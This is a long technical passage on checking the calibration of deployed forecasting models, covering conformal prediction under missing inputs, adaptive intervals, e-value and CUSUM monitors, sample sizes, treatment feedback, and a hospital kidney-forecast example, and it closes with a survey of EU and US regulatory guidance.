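One way to group cases is by which inputs are missing. Software usually fills the gaps with estimates, a step called imputation, before forecasting. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proves that conformal prediction keeps its average coverage after almost any imputation, regardless of why the values are missing. But the intervals can still be too narrow for cases that lack particular values.

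The reason is that a missing input adds uncertainty. Let

$$y = 2x + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If $x$ is known, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1. If $x$ is missing and the software fills in its average, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1} = 2.24$. Suppose $x$ is missing at random in 20% of cases.

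| | Half-width needed for 90% coverage | Coverage with one half-width of 2.08 for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ known (80% of cases) | 1.64 | 96% |
| $x$ missing (20% of cases) | 3.68 | 65% |
| All cases | | 90% |

If the share of cases without $x$ later rose to 50%, overall coverage would fall to about 81%. Missing inputs increased similarly in the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed.

Giving the model data on which inputs are missing does not necessarily solve this. Zaffran and colleagues did so with a neural network that forecasts quantiles, so its intervals could vary in width. In simulations with ten inputs, the intervals still hardly widened as more inputs went missing, and coverage fell below the target even after conformal calibration. Calibrating each pattern of missing values separately is seldom possible, because ten inputs have 1,023 patterns with at least one value present,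 and many of them rarely occur.

Their solution is to hide values in the calibration cases. If a new patient has no blood pressure reading, the method deletes blood pressure from the calibration cases too, imputes it, and measures the resulting prediction errors. One version uses only calibration cases that have every value the new case has. A second version keeps all of them, which avoids discarding data but tends to make the intervals too wide. In the table's example, the first version would use a half-width of about 3.68 whenever $x$ was missing, and coverage would stay at 90% even if missing values became more common.

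They also tested the method on 28,855 trauma patients, forecasting the level of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting, from seven inputs. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true level for more than 90% of patients overall, but for less than 90% of those with complete records. The new intervals contained it for more than 90% of the patients with complete records. Coverage can therefore be too low even when no inputs are missing, so a forecaster has to check it for complete records as well as for each pattern of missing values.

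The proof assumes that values go missing completely at random, as when a device fails. This is often false in a hospital, where staff may skip a test because a patient looks well or is too ill to wait. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption by reweighting the calibration cases after imputation, and reports much narrower intervals than earlier methods with the same guarantee. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) checks coverage separately for every pattern of missing values in its calibration set, which would not include a pattern that first appears after a sensor fails.

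### A second model that predicts the first one's failures

Missing values are easy to see, but often nobody knows which cases have become hard to forecast. Zhou and colleagues' method, audited conformal prediction, uses a small number of new cases with known outcomes to find these hard cases. It applies to forecasts of categories, for which conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of an interval.

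The method splits the new cases in two. It uses the first part to train an audit model to predict whether the old model's answer is right. The audit model can use the original inputs, the old model's confidence, and measures of how unusual a case is. Its estimate then replaces the old confidence. If the old model predicts "yes" with 95% confidence but the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this is right, the new probability of "yes" is 70%. Finally, the method applies ordinary conformal calibration to the second part.

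Zhou and colleagues tested three versions in a simulation with five possible answers, where some new cases had become inherently harder to predict. A case is "hard" if the old model's answer has at most a 50% chance of being right. The table gives results with 2,000 new labelled cases and a target of 90%.

| Method | Coverage, all cases | Coverage, hard cases | Answers per set, hard cases | Answers per set, easy cases |
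|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 90.0% | 46.5% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Retrain the model, then calibrate | 90.1% | 69.7% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Audited (three versions) | 90.2–92.3% | 86.8–92.8% | 4.0–4.6 | 1.3 |

Standard conformal prediction met its guarantee but was badly overconfident on the hard cases. The audited sets for those cases contain at least four of the five answers, so they are of little use as forecasts, but they do warn users that the model's predictions are unreliable there. Results were similar on tumour images when a tenth of the cases came from a different hospital.

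The audit model needs enough data to learn from. With 200 labelled cases, the audited versions covered only 56–74% of the hard cases. Retraining covered 81%, but only by listing almost four answers for easy and hard cases alike. One of the three versions guarantees only average coverage. The other two add guarantees for groups that the audit model defines, but those guarantees are useful only if the audit model is good.

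If the gym chain trained an audit model after the rival opened, the model could learn that forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were now right only 72% of the time. But it could not identify which members the rival would attract unless the recorded inputs contained some sign of who they were.

### Adaptive conformal inference

An audit takes a fixed batch of new cases, but the world may keep changing. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the intervals after every outcome instead. Their method keeps a working level $\alpha_t$ and uses the $1 - \alpha_t$ quantile of past errors as the half-width, so a lower level gives a wider interval. After each outcome,

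$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise.

With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.02, a miss lowers the level from 0.100 to $0.100 + 0.02 \times (0.10 - 1) = 0.082$, and a hit raises it from 0.100 to 0.102. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, so the level stays constant on average only if one forecast in ten is a miss.

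This method needs no assumption about the data. The level cannot drift far below 0, because a negative level makes the interval infinite and an infinite interval never misses. It can't drift far above 1 either, for the opposite reason. From this, Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ forecasts

$$\left|\text{observed miss rate} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1 - \alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

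With the values above and a starting level of 0.10, the miss rate over 1,000 forecasts must lie within 4.6 percentage points of the target. With the smaller step of 0.005 used in the paper's experiments, the limit is 18 points, which is hardly informative, and it falls to 1.8 points only after 10,000 forecasts. Larger steps adapt faster but make the interval widths fluctuate more.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that average coverage over a long stream is a weaker guarantee than the one for exchangeable data. A forecaster could achieve 90% coverage by giving infinite intervals nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time. Real intervals are less extreme, but the guarantee still allows misses to cluster in a crisis if there are few enough in quiet times.

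The method also widens intervals only after errors have occurred, so if outcomes arrive a month late, the first correction is a month late too. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve and their standard deviation suddenly doubles. The old 90% interval now misses 41% of outcomes. If the method keeps using the old errors for its quantiles, with a step of 0.02, the level takes about 17 forecasts to fall from 0.10 to 0.02 on an average path. Over those forecasts, the intervals miss about six outcomes instead of two, and by the end they still miss almost a quarter of outcomes.

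Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four, chosen because fixed conformal intervals clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, the fixed intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed within the range expected by chance on all four stocks, and the method also did well on the other eight. But this coverage is averaged over 500 trading days, so a very bad first week of the crisis would hardly affect it.

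### Tests that can be read at any time

Adaptive intervals adjust automatically, but deciding whether the model is broken requires a test. Ordinary tests assume that the number of outcomes is fixed in advance, and repeating one every day adds false alarms, just as testing many variables does. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a false alarm is almost certain over a year. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) therefore classes p-values as invalid for continuous monitoring and recommends e-values.

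An e-value is the payoff of a bet against the model. Suppose a model gives 90% intervals, and a sceptic suspects that they really miss 20% of outcomes. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it on each forecast, at these odds:

$$E_t = \begin{cases} 0.2/0.1 = 2 & \text{if the outcome falls outside the interval},\\ 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 & \text{if it falls inside.}\end{cases}$$

If the intervals are calibrated, the average payoff is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.89 = 1$, so the sceptic can't expect to gain. After $t$ forecasts the sceptic's capital is the product $E_1 E_2 \cdots E_t$. Its expected value never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The forecaster can therefore check the capital after every outcome and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

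If the intervals miss 20% of outcomes, the capital grows by about 4.5% per forecast and reaches 20 after roughly 67 forecasts. If they miss 30%, it reaches 20 after about 24 forecasts.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) developed such tests for whole probability distributions and applied them to weather forecasts. The bets are on the probability integral transform, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts several steps ahead need more care because their outcomes overlap. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes one solution. It runs a separate sequence of bets for each step of the horizon, averages the highest capital each has reached, and multiplies the threshold by $e \ln h$ for a horizon of $h$ steps. For monthly forecasts a year ahead, the threshold rises from 20 to about 135.

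Grob and colleagues applied the tests to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models were mostly well calibrated, but Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast many economic series together, were generally overconfident. This was clearest in the United States around the financial crisis and in the euro area around the post-pandemic inflation surge. Tests on the whole sample often missed such episodes, partly because opposite errors can cancel out when pooled.

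### How long detection takes

The simple bet is slow to detect a rise in the miss rate if the model starts out well calibrated. After 100 forecasts with the expected 10 misses, the sceptic's capital has shrunk from 1 to 0.026. If the miss rate then rises to 20%, it takes about 150 more forecasts for the capital to reach 20, instead of the 67 it would take starting from 1.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point:

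$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \ln E_t).$$

A long record of good forecasts then no longer delays the alarm. However, a chart left running will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but also delays real ones.

Farran's PITMonitor keeps the lifetime limit on false alarms. It starts a new bet at every forecast and gives later bets smaller shares of the initial capital. However, it tests for a change in the distribution of the probability integral transform, so a model that has always been overconfident to the same degree would not cause an alarm, while one that became better calibrated might.

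Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with a change after 2,500 forecasts. The table compares it with two detectors that monitor the size of the errors. Each delay is the average number of forecasts between the change and the alarm.

| Detector | False alarms before the change | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that began in part of the input range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
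| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

ADWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones, did better than PITMonitor in every column. But it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms under unlimited monitoring, so they could add up over a longer period. The test may also have favoured ADWIN, because the simulated changes made the errors larger. A detector that uses only errors might miss a change that left accuracy the same but made the stated probabilities too extreme. DDM detected the local change in only 22% of streams, so its delay in the last column is based only on the easiest cases.

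The delay of 1,919 is the most worrying result for detecting confident errors, because these errors often affect only one kind of case. While the change affected only part of the input range, forecasts for the rest stayed good, which weakened the evidence of a problem.

Delays can also be long if a monitor has to distinguish one kind of miscalibration from another. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors models that forecast which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, and the average forecast becomes too low even if the model still separates likely from unlikely cases as well as before. Xu's test therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and bets only on which loans were repaid early. This isolates the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when forecasts are too extreme.

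In a simulation with 4,000 loans a month, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year. A version of Xu's test that restarts its bets every month detected the fall in 99% of runs, with a median delay of 45 months. A CUSUM chart detected it in every run, with a median delay of 16 months. Both delays are too long for someone who needs to know within a year. The CUSUM chart also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the overall level of repayments changed greatly, while Xu's test raised none.

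The choice of boundary also mattered on real American mortgages, because a test against a tolerance can only show that a model has become worse than its owner agreed to accept. The slope was already 0.76 in the period Xu used to set up the monitor, and the main test was designed to raise an alarm only if the slope fell below 0.65. It raised no alarm from 2016 to 2025 for a model that nobody had updated since 2015, although the estimated slope of 0.76 means that the model's forecasts were too extreme throughout.

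### When the guarantee does not apply

A monitor's guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumptions behind its bets. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a monitor that bets against exchangeability. It tracked the errors of three time series models, including Chronos-2, while a second program continually corrected their forecasts on data such as electricity use, traffic and weather. All 135 runs raised an alarm, when at most about 7 should have if the errors had been exchangeable.

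Some of these alarms may have been correct, since real series change. But Han and Qu also ran the full system on artificial series that contained no change, and it raised an alarm in all 60 runs. When they gave the monitor independent random numbers instead of the system's errors, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the monitor worked as designed. The system's errors therefore broke the assumption of exchangeability, but these tests do not show which part of the system was responsible. One possible cause is that successive errors depended on each other, since each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next. Some of the automatic responses to these alarms made the forecasts much worse.

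Tests of calibration are less affected by this problem than tests of exchangeability, because they allow the data to be dependent. For forecasts one step ahead, calibration as Grob and colleagues define it requires the misses to be independent even if inflation is not. If misses cluster, the forecasts did not use all the available information, and an alarm is justified. For longer horizons, the separate sequences of bets account for the overlap, which Han and Qu's monitor did not.

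## Calibration checks in the monitoring of a deployed model

These checks depend on keeping the right records and making someone responsible for responding to alarms. Suppose a hospital operates on ten patients a day and uses a model to forecast each patient's kidney function 30 days after the operation. For each patient, the model gives a 90% interval for a blood test result and a probability of kidney failure.

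In an invented example, new laboratory software delays one of the model's inputs for a fifth of patients, and the model uses an average value instead. The prediction intervals for those patients now cover 65% of outcomes. The other intervals still cover 90%, so overall coverage falls to 85%. The fault resembles those in the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed.

### What to record and what to check first

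For each forecast, the hospital should store:

- the time and the version of the model
- every input as the model received it, with its age and a mark if it was missing
- the whole forecast, not only whether it passed an alert threshold
- who saw the forecast and what treatment followed
- the outcome, and the date on which it became known.

The inputs are the easiest of these to get wrong. By April, the hospital's database will include the delayed results. Anyone who uses it to reconstruct the March forecasts will be working from complete records, so the forecasts they test will be better than the ones doctors saw. Kopanitsa avoided this by extracting the inputs as they stood when each model ran.

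The hospital can count missing inputs on the same day. If the laboratory result used to be missing for 2% of patients, three days of forecasts should include about 0.6 missing results, or about six with the fault. An alarm at four or more would have an 88% chance of detecting the fault within three days, and about a 0.3% chance of going off in a three-day period without the fault. The hospital can also test for changed inputs at this stage, but it can't check coverage until the blood test results arrive.

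| Check | Outcomes needed | Likely date of an alarm | Who responds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | None | March 3 | Staff who run the data feeds |
| Coverage for patients with the result missing | About 14 | April 6 | The team responsible for the model |
| Coverage for all patients | About 250 | April 25 | The team responsible for the model, with senior clinicians |

Kopanitsa recommends checking operational signals first, for early warning, and then outcomes, for confirmation. A count of missing inputs doesn't show how wrong the forecasts are, but the hospital can repair a laboratory feed without knowing that.

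Kopanitsa also argues that model developers can't be solely responsible, because many faults start in clinical work or in data systems. The developer of the kidney model could not fix the laboratory's software. The hospital should therefore agree on how to respond to each alarm, and who will respond, before the model goes into use.

### The earliest date for confirming a fault

A test of outcomes cannot finish before

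$$\text{start of the fault} + \text{time to make } n \text{ forecasts} + \text{label delay}.$$

The hospital needs 26 days, from March 1 to March 26, to make 253 forecasts with the kidney model. The last of their outcomes arrives 30 days later, on April 25, and by then the hospital has issued 560 forecasts with the fault. A hospital with 100 patients a day would make the 253 forecasts in three days but would still have to wait until April 2 for the last outcome. Having more patients shortens only the time needed to make the forecasts, and no test could find evidence of the fault in the outcomes before March 31, when the first ones arrive.

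The hospital should group forecasts by the date it made them and score a group only after the 30-day period has ended for every forecast in it. Kidney failures enter the record as they happen, so on March 15 every known outcome among the March patients would be a failure. Scoring only those patients would overstate the failure rate, and counting the rest as healthy would understate it.

If the patients who never return for the blood test are mostly the sickest or the healthiest, coverage among those who do return may be misleading however long the hospital waits.

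### How many outcomes a check needs

Suppose the hospital wants a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a fall in coverage from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The number of independent outcomes it needs is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard bell curve with 95% and 80% of the area below them. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85,

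$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.300 + 0.842 \times 0.357}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 253.$$

A calibrated model would miss about 25 of these outcomes, and the faulty one misses about 38. The test raises an alarm at 34 or more misses.

| What the hospital wants to detect | Outcomes needed | Time to make the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage down from 90% to 80% | 70 | 1 week |
| Coverage down from 90% to 85% | 250 | 4 weeks |
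| Coverage down from 90% to 88% | 1,470 | 5 months |
| Coverage down from 90% to 85% in one of ten equal groups | 4,600 | 15 months |
| An event with a stated risk of 2% that happens 3% of the time | 1,400 | 5 months |
| An event with a stated risk of 0.2% that happens 0.3% of the time | 14,300 | 4 years |

Testing calibration in ten groups requires far more than ten times 250 outcomes. With the Bonferroni correction, each of the ten tests uses a significance level of 0.5%, which raises the requirement to about 460 outcomes per group. Groups are also seldom the same size, and one with 2% of the patients would take more than six years to reach 460 outcomes.

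Pooling all patients makes a drop in one group hard to detect. If coverage falls from 90% to 85% in one of ten equal groups, overall coverage falls only to 89.5%, and detecting that would take about 22,600 outcomes. It is probably better to test a few groups that the hospital has reason to worry about, such as patients with a missing laboratory result. Their coverage has fallen so far that the test needs only about 14 of them.

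For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of forecasts. In each of the last two rows, the hospital would expect about 28 events if the stated risks were right and about 42 if they were too low.

All these figures assume independent errors. If forecasts come in clusters of $m$ and the misses within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the hospital needs about

$$n\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

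forecasts. System A in Kopanitsa's study made 1.24 million forecasts for 105,000 patients, or about 12 for each. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, the factor would be 6.5, and 250 forecasts would contain as much information as 38 independent ones.

Even with one forecast per patient, the outcomes may not be independent. The ten patients operated on the same day share staff and equipment, and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes would raise the requirement from 253 outcomes to about 480. This would move the likely date of confirmation from April 25 to May 18.

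The formula also assumes that the hospital looks at the result only once. If the hospital wants to look every day, it needs one of the sequential tests.

### When a forecast changes its own outcome

Successful treatment can make a correct forecast look too high, as may have happened with System A. If the hospital then lowers the model's forecasts, patients may be worse off.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of kidney failure without treatment. Treatment halves the risk, and staff treat anyone whose forecast risk is at least 30%. The model correctly forecasts a 40% untreated risk for these patients, staff treat them, and 20% have kidney failure. The hospital concludes that the model is overconfident and recalibrates it to forecast 20% for such patients. The next patients like these fall below the threshold, receive no treatment, and 40% of them have kidney failure. Another recalibration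 would raise the forecast to 40% again.

Treatment can also hide an error. If the model had wrongly predicted a 20% risk for these patients, and doctors had treated them for other reasons, 20% would have had kidney failure and the model would have looked calibrated.

Kopanitsa points out that operational signals are less exposed to this problem because they are available before treatment takes effect, but that they don't solve it. They show whether the data feed is working, not what would have happened to a patient without treatment. Several methods can provide more information about that outcome, but each has a drawback.

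- The hospital can run the model silently before launch, so that nobody acts on its forecasts. Patients get no benefit during that time, and the test can't reveal faults that begin later.
- It can withhold the forecasts for a random share of patients after launch. This is the most reliable check, because only chance separates these patients from the rest. But withholding 5% of the forecasts would yield 250 outcomes only after 500 days, and some patients would miss a useful warning. These patients would also still receive ordinary care, so the check measures their risk under that care, not their risk without any treatment.
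- It can record every treatment and use untreated patients to estimate what would have happened to similar treated ones. If staff treat 80% of the patients above the threshold, each untreated patient has to stand for five. This fails if the reasons for treatment are not in the records. If staff leave the healthiest-looking patients untreated, perhaps only 30% of them will have kidney failure, and a correct forecast of 40% will again look too high.
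- It can check an earlier outcome, such as a blood test taken before treatment starts. The model may forecast the next morning well and the next month badly, however.

Withholding forecasts only for patients near the treatment threshold might be easier to justify, since doctors are least sure what to do for them. But the check would reveal little about the highest stated risks, where confident errors matter most.

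### Choosing a response

After an alarm, the hospital has roughly seven options. The first ones need few or no outcomes and are easy to reverse.

1. Repair the data feed. For the kidney model this removes the cause. Recalibrating first would fit the model to a fault that somebody may fix next week, and the correction would then be wrong.
2. Abstain, or hand the case to a person. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, chose this for an online risk calculator, which stops if any of its seven inputs is missing. In the kidney example, doctors would have to assess two patients a day without the model.
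3. Widen the intervals. If errors follow bell curves, making every interval 14% wider would bring overall coverage back to about 90%. But coverage would be 94% for patients with complete inputs and only 71% for the others, so it is better to widen only the intervals for patients with the missing result.
4. Correct the intercept. This moves every probability up or down by the same amount on the log-odds scale. It suits a model whose risks are all too high or all too low, and needs only enough events to estimate their overall frequency.
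5. Recalibrate the slope as well, or fit a more flexible correction. This can pull extreme forecasts back towards the average, but it needs outcomes for patients across the range of stated risks.
6. Retrain the model. This is the only one of the corrections that can improve a poor ranking by learning new relationships. It needs the most data, and the new model needs its own validation. A model retrained on the March records might also learn to rely on the laboratory's filled-in averages.
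7. Withdraw the model. The hospital then needs another way to make the decision, which is a good reason to keep the old procedure in working order.

The hospital can withdraw a model without first trying everything else in the order. If confident errors could kill patients, it should suspend the forecasts first and look for the cause afterwards. Kopanitsa lists both suspension and recalibration among the actions a hospital can take before outcomes confirm a problem. Recalibration is harder at that stage because it has to be fitted to outcomes. The hospital could use older outcomes, but they may not reflect the fault.

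### An intercept correction for Kawasaki disease

Zhang and colleagues built a calculator that estimates the risk of medium or giant aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation that can damage the heart's arteries. They trained the model at a hospital in Suzhou, China, where 2.4% of children had such aneurysms, and tested it at one in Fuzhou, where 9.7% did. Heart scans determined the outcome before the main treatment began, so the treatment could not have affected it, but this also makes the model closer to a diagnosis than a forecast.

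Before correction, the model's risks were far too high at both hospitals.

| | Suzhou test patients | Fuzhou, before correction | Fuzhou, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events divided by expected events | 0.054 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.201 | 0.241 | 0.089 |

(The Suzhou column also shows results before correction.)

The different event rates can't be the main cause of the error at Fuzhou, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to them. A model calibrated for a rate of 2.4% should give risks that are too low at a hospital with a rate of 9.7%, but this model's risks were too high. They implied about 205 cases among the 443 children, and there were 43.

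The training method explains the error better. Because few of the children had aneurysms, Zhang and colleagues generated additional examples until aneurysm cases made up 49% of the training data. They acknowledge that this distorted the predicted risks at Suzhou, and it would have done the same at Fuzhou, where the model's average predicted risk was about 46%, close to the share of aneurysm cases in its training data.

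If only the event rate $\pi$ differs between the training data and the hospital, the correction is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{hospital}}/(1-\pi_{\text{hospital}})}{\pi_{\text{training}}/(1-\pi_{\text{training}})}.$$

A stated risk of 50% then becomes about 2.5% at Suzhou and 10% at Fuzhou. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the shift from each hospital's outcomes, which should give similar results.

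The difference in event rates affects the size of the correction. If Fuzhou had used Suzhou's correction, the model would have implied only about 12 cases, by a rough calculation, instead of 43. The hospital's risk estimates, which had been much too high, would then have been much too low.

Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested the correction on the same children, which guaranteed a ratio of 1.00 after correction. Only a test on new patients would show whether the correction lasts. The Brier score of 0.089 is also slightly worse than the 0.088 that would result from giving every child a risk of 9.7%.

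The correction also could not fix the slope, because adding the same amount to every child's log-odds leaves the differences between children unchanged. The corrected model still overstated risks above 20%, so a doctor who looked only at the highest-risk children would see overconfident forecasts. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected model was more useful than treating all the children alike at decision thresholds between 7% and 22%.

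Forty-three events are too few to estimate the slope well, so recalibrating it, the obvious next step, would be unreliable. After correction, the slope's 95% interval ran from 0.29 to 0.99, so the forecasts might need to be much less extreme or hardly changed at all. The sample still exceeded the minimum that Zhang and colleagues had calculated in advance, 330 children with 33 events. A minimum sample size depends on how much uncertainty its user will accept, and reaching it doesn't make every measure of calibration precise.

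### Monitoring in practice

Published evidence shows that organisations can do much of this monitoring, but provides less information about how many do. Kopanitsa reviewed studies of eight deployed medical systems or programmes, including sepsis alerts, eye screening and stroke imaging. Final outcomes mostly took days to months to arrive, while signals such as missing inputs, image quality and staff response times to alerts were available much sooner. However, researchers had rarely tested whether these signals predicted a decline in performance, and most had measured performance only at isolated times.

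Kopanitsa chose these eight systems as examples, so they can't show what share of hospitals check calibration. The review of studies on antibiotic resistance, few of which assessed calibration, can't show this either, because it covers published research rather than what hospitals do with models in use.

Kopanitsa's own study comes closer to a monitoring programme. Kopanitsa calculated monthly calibration slopes from data that the organisation already collected. But the analysis was retrospective, so it shows what monitoring could have found, not whether staff would have acted on it. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or whose thresholds it had changed. This kept the comparison clean, but it also ruled out any system whose staff had noticed a fault and corrected the model.

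### Official rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after sale. Under Article 72, as adopted in 2024, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, but the article does not mention calibration.

Most of the related duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the main requirements for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and education. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The European Commission must publish guidance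 on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, and could use it to recommend calibration checks.

The status of Article 72 itself is less clear. Digital Policy Alert reports that the monitoring and incident-reporting duties began to apply on August 2, 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in some of those products. But lawmakers postponed until 2028 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. It is hard to see how a provider could fully carry out the duties without those rules.

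The US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comments in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, but this request does not require anyone to monitor calibration.

American bank regulators have issued more detailed advice. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced guidance from 2011. The full text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes both before and during use, including for models bought from vendors. If performance departs meaningfully from expectations, banks should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. However, the guidance does not list calibration as something to measure, so a bank could follow it by tracking only how well a model ranks borrowers.

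The guidance is also voluntary. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which jointly issued the guidance, confirms that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

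It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional model of loan defaults but not a language model that forecasts them. The OCC (2026) later published a framework for bank examiners that applies mainly to those systems. Performance monitoring is one of the framework's 16 components, but it gives examiners illustrative considerations and leaves them to judge how closely to examine each use.
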